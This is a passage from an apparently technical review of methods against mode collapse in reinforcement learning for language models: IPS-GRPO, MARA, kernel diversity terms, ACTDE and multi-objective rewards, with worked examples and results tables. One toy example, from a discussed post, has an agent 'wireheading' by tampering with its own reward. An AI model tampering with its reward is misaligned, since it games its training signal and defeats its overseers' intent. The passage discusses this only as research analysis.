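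If B is missing from the group, all the scaled rewards are 1 and nothing changes, so the method can't bring back an outcome that the policy no longer samples. It also has no effect when all eight outcomes differ, because every reward is then multiplied by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation removes. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so IPS-GRPO will rarely differ from GRPO on them unless someone first sorts the responses into types.

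On the grid with 35 paths to one end point and 7 to the other, IPS-GRPO kept both end points about equally common, but the policy still settled on a few paths to each. This supports the explanation based on frequency, because the correction counted end points, not individual paths.

Sinha and colleagues also used grids with equally high peaks, four in two dimensions and sixteen in four dimensions. The table gives the distance between the learned distribution and a target distribution proportional to reward.

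| Method | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| IPS-GRPO | 0.0030 | 0.00037 |

The distances must be averages over grid cells, so only the relative improvements are comparable between columns. IPS-GRPO reduced the distance by 89% in two dimensions but by only 29% in four. A larger grid makes repeats within a group rarer, which weakens the correction. The target may also contribute, because every cell has a reward of at least 0.1 and the peaks occupy a tiny part of the four-dimensional grid. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 on a fine grid, the peaks hold about a third of the target's probability in two dimensions but only about 3% in four, so a policy that matched the four-dimensional target perfectly would nearly always land outside them.

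The strongest evidence for IPS comes from HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. For example, a model might propose causal graphs that fit some observations, or block structures that match a view from above. *Recovery* is the share of valid answers found in the model's samples, so unlike pass@k it counts different correct answers directly. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer.

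| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the table has no figures for the model before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall, which is consistent with its target, since that keeps the probabilities of equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the reference model.

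The gains depended on the settings in a way that the theory doesn't explain well. IPS-GRPO sets a minimum for the estimated share of an outcome, to stop rare outcomes from getting very large rewards. With groups of eight on the causal task, a minimum of 0.1 has no effect, since one appearance is already a share of 0.125. Raising the minimum to 0.2 weakens the correction, yet recovery rose from 27.5% to 42.0%. With groups of 32, the same change lowered recovery from 35.3% to 25.6%. The pattern is irregular, although Sinha and colleagues see a clear trade-off between bias and variance in it. The 43.9% in the table is the best of 15 settings.

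### Making all good outcomes equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. The optimum under the penalty is proportional to q exp(r/β), so two outcomes are equally likely if the less familiar one has a suitably higher reward. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), makes this adjustment for every outcome whose reward is at or above a threshold. It picks the good outcome z that is most likely under the reference and gives each good outcome i the new reward

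r̄ᵢ = r_z + β(log q_z − log qᵢ).

Substituting this into the optimum cancels qᵢ, so all good outcomes get the same probability. Outcomes below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the four-outcome example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the anchor z is C, the most likely good outcome. A's reward becomes 0.93 and B's 1.04, while C's stays at 0.9. The optimum gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and D 0.00002. B has the highest reward because it is rare, even though it is no better than A.

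If the threshold is 0.95, only A and B count as good, and the optimum is about 40% each for A and B and 20% for C. Choosing the threshold therefore means choosing which differences in reward to ignore. This can help if the differences are noise in a learned reward model, but MARA also removes real differences above the threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on the task described earlier, where nearly every run with an ordinary KL penalty settled on either 1 or 2. Many MARA runs produced both answers about equally often and still scored well. This doesn't show what caused the collapse, because moving the target to an even split also gives better protection against drift. The pull back towards a KL-penalised optimum is proportional to p₁p₂, which is largest at an even split.

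The second test used open-ended requests to Qwen3-1.7B, with a learned reward model for training and a different one for evaluation.

| Method | Reward in evaluation | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
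| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues say that MARA improves diversity with no loss of quality. The table supports this for diversity in word sequences but not in meaning, because every trained model was less varied in meaning than the starting model. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version clearly differs from the others.

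A policy that gives every correct string the same probability may not be what a user wants. Most correct answers to a question are long and padded, because there are many more long strings than short ones, so such a policy would seldom produce a concise answer.

### Two tests on molecules

Both research groups also tried their methods on drug design, where chemists want many different candidates. They adapted the same two scoring tasks, SYNTH and ALL-AMIDE, which reward molecules that bind to a target protein and can be synthesised. The baseline was REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecules. The table shows the number of unique molecules found with scores above a threshold.

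| Task and threshold | REINVENT (GX-Chen) | MARA | REINVENT (Sinha) | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

MARA's gains are small, between 4% and 12%. At the lower SYNTH threshold, it found more unique molecules than REINVENT but fewer structurally different groups of them (59 compared with 67).

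IPS-GRPO's gains look much larger, but the results in the two REINVENT columns differ too much to trust the size of those gains. On ALL-AMIDE, the baseline in Sinha and colleagues' test found one molecule above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while in GX-Chen and colleagues' test it found a hundred in about 1,430. A difference in set-up probably made the first baseline perform worse. Sinha and colleagues also replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO and didn't test plain GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by frequency.

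### Counting methods instead of strings

Entropy has the same weakness as an even spread over strings, since it ignores content. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore combine it with a term that takes account of content. With the symbols changed slightly, they add

αH(p) − κ Σ pᵢpⱼkᵢⱼ

to the average reward, where kᵢⱼ measures the similarity of responses i and j and the sum runs over all pairs. The sum is the average similarity of two random responses, the measure described earlier for telling varied methods from varied wording. The term lowers the effective reward of each response by 2κ times its average similarity to everything the policy produces. A new wording of a common method therefore gets the full deduction, while a new method gets little or none.

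Suppose method X can be worded in 1,000 ways and method Y in one, and all 1,001 responses are correct. Let the kernel k be 1 for two responses that use the same method and 0 otherwise. The entropy term alone would give X 99.9% of the probability, while the kernel term alone would give each method half. With an entropy weight of α = 0.01 and a kernel weight of κ = 1, X gets about 52%, and the entropy term spreads that share evenly over its wordings.

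The kernel can also keep a slightly worse method in the policy. Suppose that in the four-outcome example, A and B are two wordings of one method, while C and D each use a different method. With κ = 0.1 and no entropy term, the best policy gives A and B a combined probability of 75% and C 25%, for an average reward of 0.975. If κ is 0.05 or less, the best policy gives C zero probability.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add an entropy term with a weight of at most 10⁻⁴ to guarantee an optimum inside the simplex. This rules out probabilities of exactly zero but hardly helps in practice, because even at a weight of 10⁻⁴, a shortfall of 0.1 in effective reward divides an outcome's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Any useful variety has to come from larger values of α or κ.

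Their proof that the optimum is unique also requires the matrix of similarity scores to be positive semidefinite, which it may not be if the scores are simple yes-or-no judgements. If response 1 resembles 2 and 2 resembles 3, but 1 does not resemble 3, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and the proof no longer applies. A bigger difficulty is finding a score that reflects whether two responses use the same method. Lee and colleagues found that common measures of wording and meaning often do not. Rewarding dissimilarity could also encourage novel wrong answers, so Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest applying the kernel only to correct answers.

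### Limiting how much a reward can teach

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn argue that collapse occurs because the same reward can reinforce an action again and again. The better of two actions keeps a positive advantage as long as the policy sometimes takes the other. Their alternative, *action-conditioned TD error* (ACTDE), subtracts the predicted reward of the action taken instead of the policy's average reward. Once the prediction is accurate, the action gets no further reinforcement.

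For a single choice, if predictions start at zero and move a fraction a of the way to the observed reward r each time, an action's updates add up to r/a. The final policy is then proportional to q exp(r/a), where q is the starting policy, which is the optimum under a KL penalty of weight a. With a = 1 in the four-outcome example, the final probabilities are 36% for A, 12% for B, 43% for C and 9% for D. The average reward is only 0.87, and further training doesn't improve it.

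The post overstates the protection this gives. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for *wireheading* (tampering with its own reward), and starts with a 99% chance of wireheading. Turner and Einhorn give pizza a final probability of 0.02%, but their own rule, with a = 1, gives about 10⁻⁴¹. Like a KL penalty, finite reinforcement keeps probabilities from reaching exactly zero but can still leave them effectively zero.

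Einhorn also trained a small transformer on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The single best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned it almost at once, and concentrating on one strategy was the right result here. ACTDE kept a mixture, but the results varied between runs and the policy seemed to drift slowly towards choosing at random.

### When concentration is a fault

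A reply under the post makes this objection in general terms, arguing that once we know with confidence which option is best, we should choose it nearly every time. If the options are ice cream and a slap in the face, a policy that keeps mixing them adds to its losses forever. Another commenter imagines a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a co-worker. Under ACTDE with a = 1 and an even start, the robot would choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 decisions.

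Turner answered that he sees reward as a tool for shaping how a network makes decisions, not as a statement of which option is best. A network might learn to reason well without unlimited reinforcement. This is a reasonable point about training, but it doesn't justify a trained system that still picks the slap.

The case for variety is much stronger when the reward is uncertain and someone will test the results. Suppose a laboratory can test ten molecules, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are so similar that all work or all fail, the chance of finding a drug is 10%. If they succeed or fail independently, it is 65%. The average number of successes is 1 in both cases, so an objective that averages over single outcomes gives both sets the same score. The laboratory wants at least one success, and the chance of that depends on the whole set.

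The case for keeping several outcomes is less clear when users differ in taste. Without information about who is asking, a model satisfies the most users by always giving the majority's answer. With a 55–45 split, that satisfies 55% of users, while choosing at random in proportion to their preferences satisfies only 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. Variety helps if the model shows both answers, asks which one the user prefers, or adjusts when the user states a preference. Choosing at random could still be fairer to the minority, but fairness is a separate goal from satisfying the most users.

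Search also needs variety while a better outcome may remain undiscovered. In the post's example, a model learns to talk about weddings and may never try a phrase about a party that would earn twice the reward. But exploration has risks, and one commenter points out that breaking a leg to see what happens may rule out further experiments.

### Several rewards at once

If people value several qualities, developers often score each one separately and maximise a weighted sum. Suppose three answers have the following scores.

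| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose X scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, Y scores the reverse, and Z scores 0.4 on both. Neither X nor Y beats Z on both qualities. But if accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals are w for X, 1 − w for Y and 0.4 for Z. Either X or Y always totals at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects Z. In general, if we plot each outcome's scores as a point, a fixed weighted sum can only select points on the upper-right boundary of their *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Z lies below that boundary. If Z scored 0.6 on both qualities, it would lie on the boundary and win for values of w between 0.4 and 0.6.

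Mixing policies makes every point of the hull attainable on average. An even mixture of X and Y averages 0.5 on both qualities, which is better than Z on each. A weighted sum still can't single out this mixture, because with equal weights every mixture of X and Y ties, and with any other weights the best policy uses only one of them. A different way of combining the scores can select either Z or the even mixture.

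| Number maximised | Best policy | Average accuracy and clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the equally weighted sum | any mixture of X and Y | anything from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| Average of each answer's lower score | Z only | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Lower of the two average scores | half X, half Y | (0.5, 0.5) |

All three objectives are single numbers. The second gives each answer a fixed score before averaging, so it is linear in the policy and has a deterministic optimum. The molecule tasks also work this way, scoring each molecule by the geometric mean of four scores. The third objective averages first and then takes the minimum, so it is not linear in the policy, and the mixture is strictly best.

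The mixture is better than Z only if the averages matter. They can matter for a magazine, which can alternate between accurate articles and clear ones. But a patient who takes one pill gains nothing from a policy that alternates between a potent poison and a harmless placebo, even if the policy's average scores for potency and safety are higher than those of a mediocre drug.
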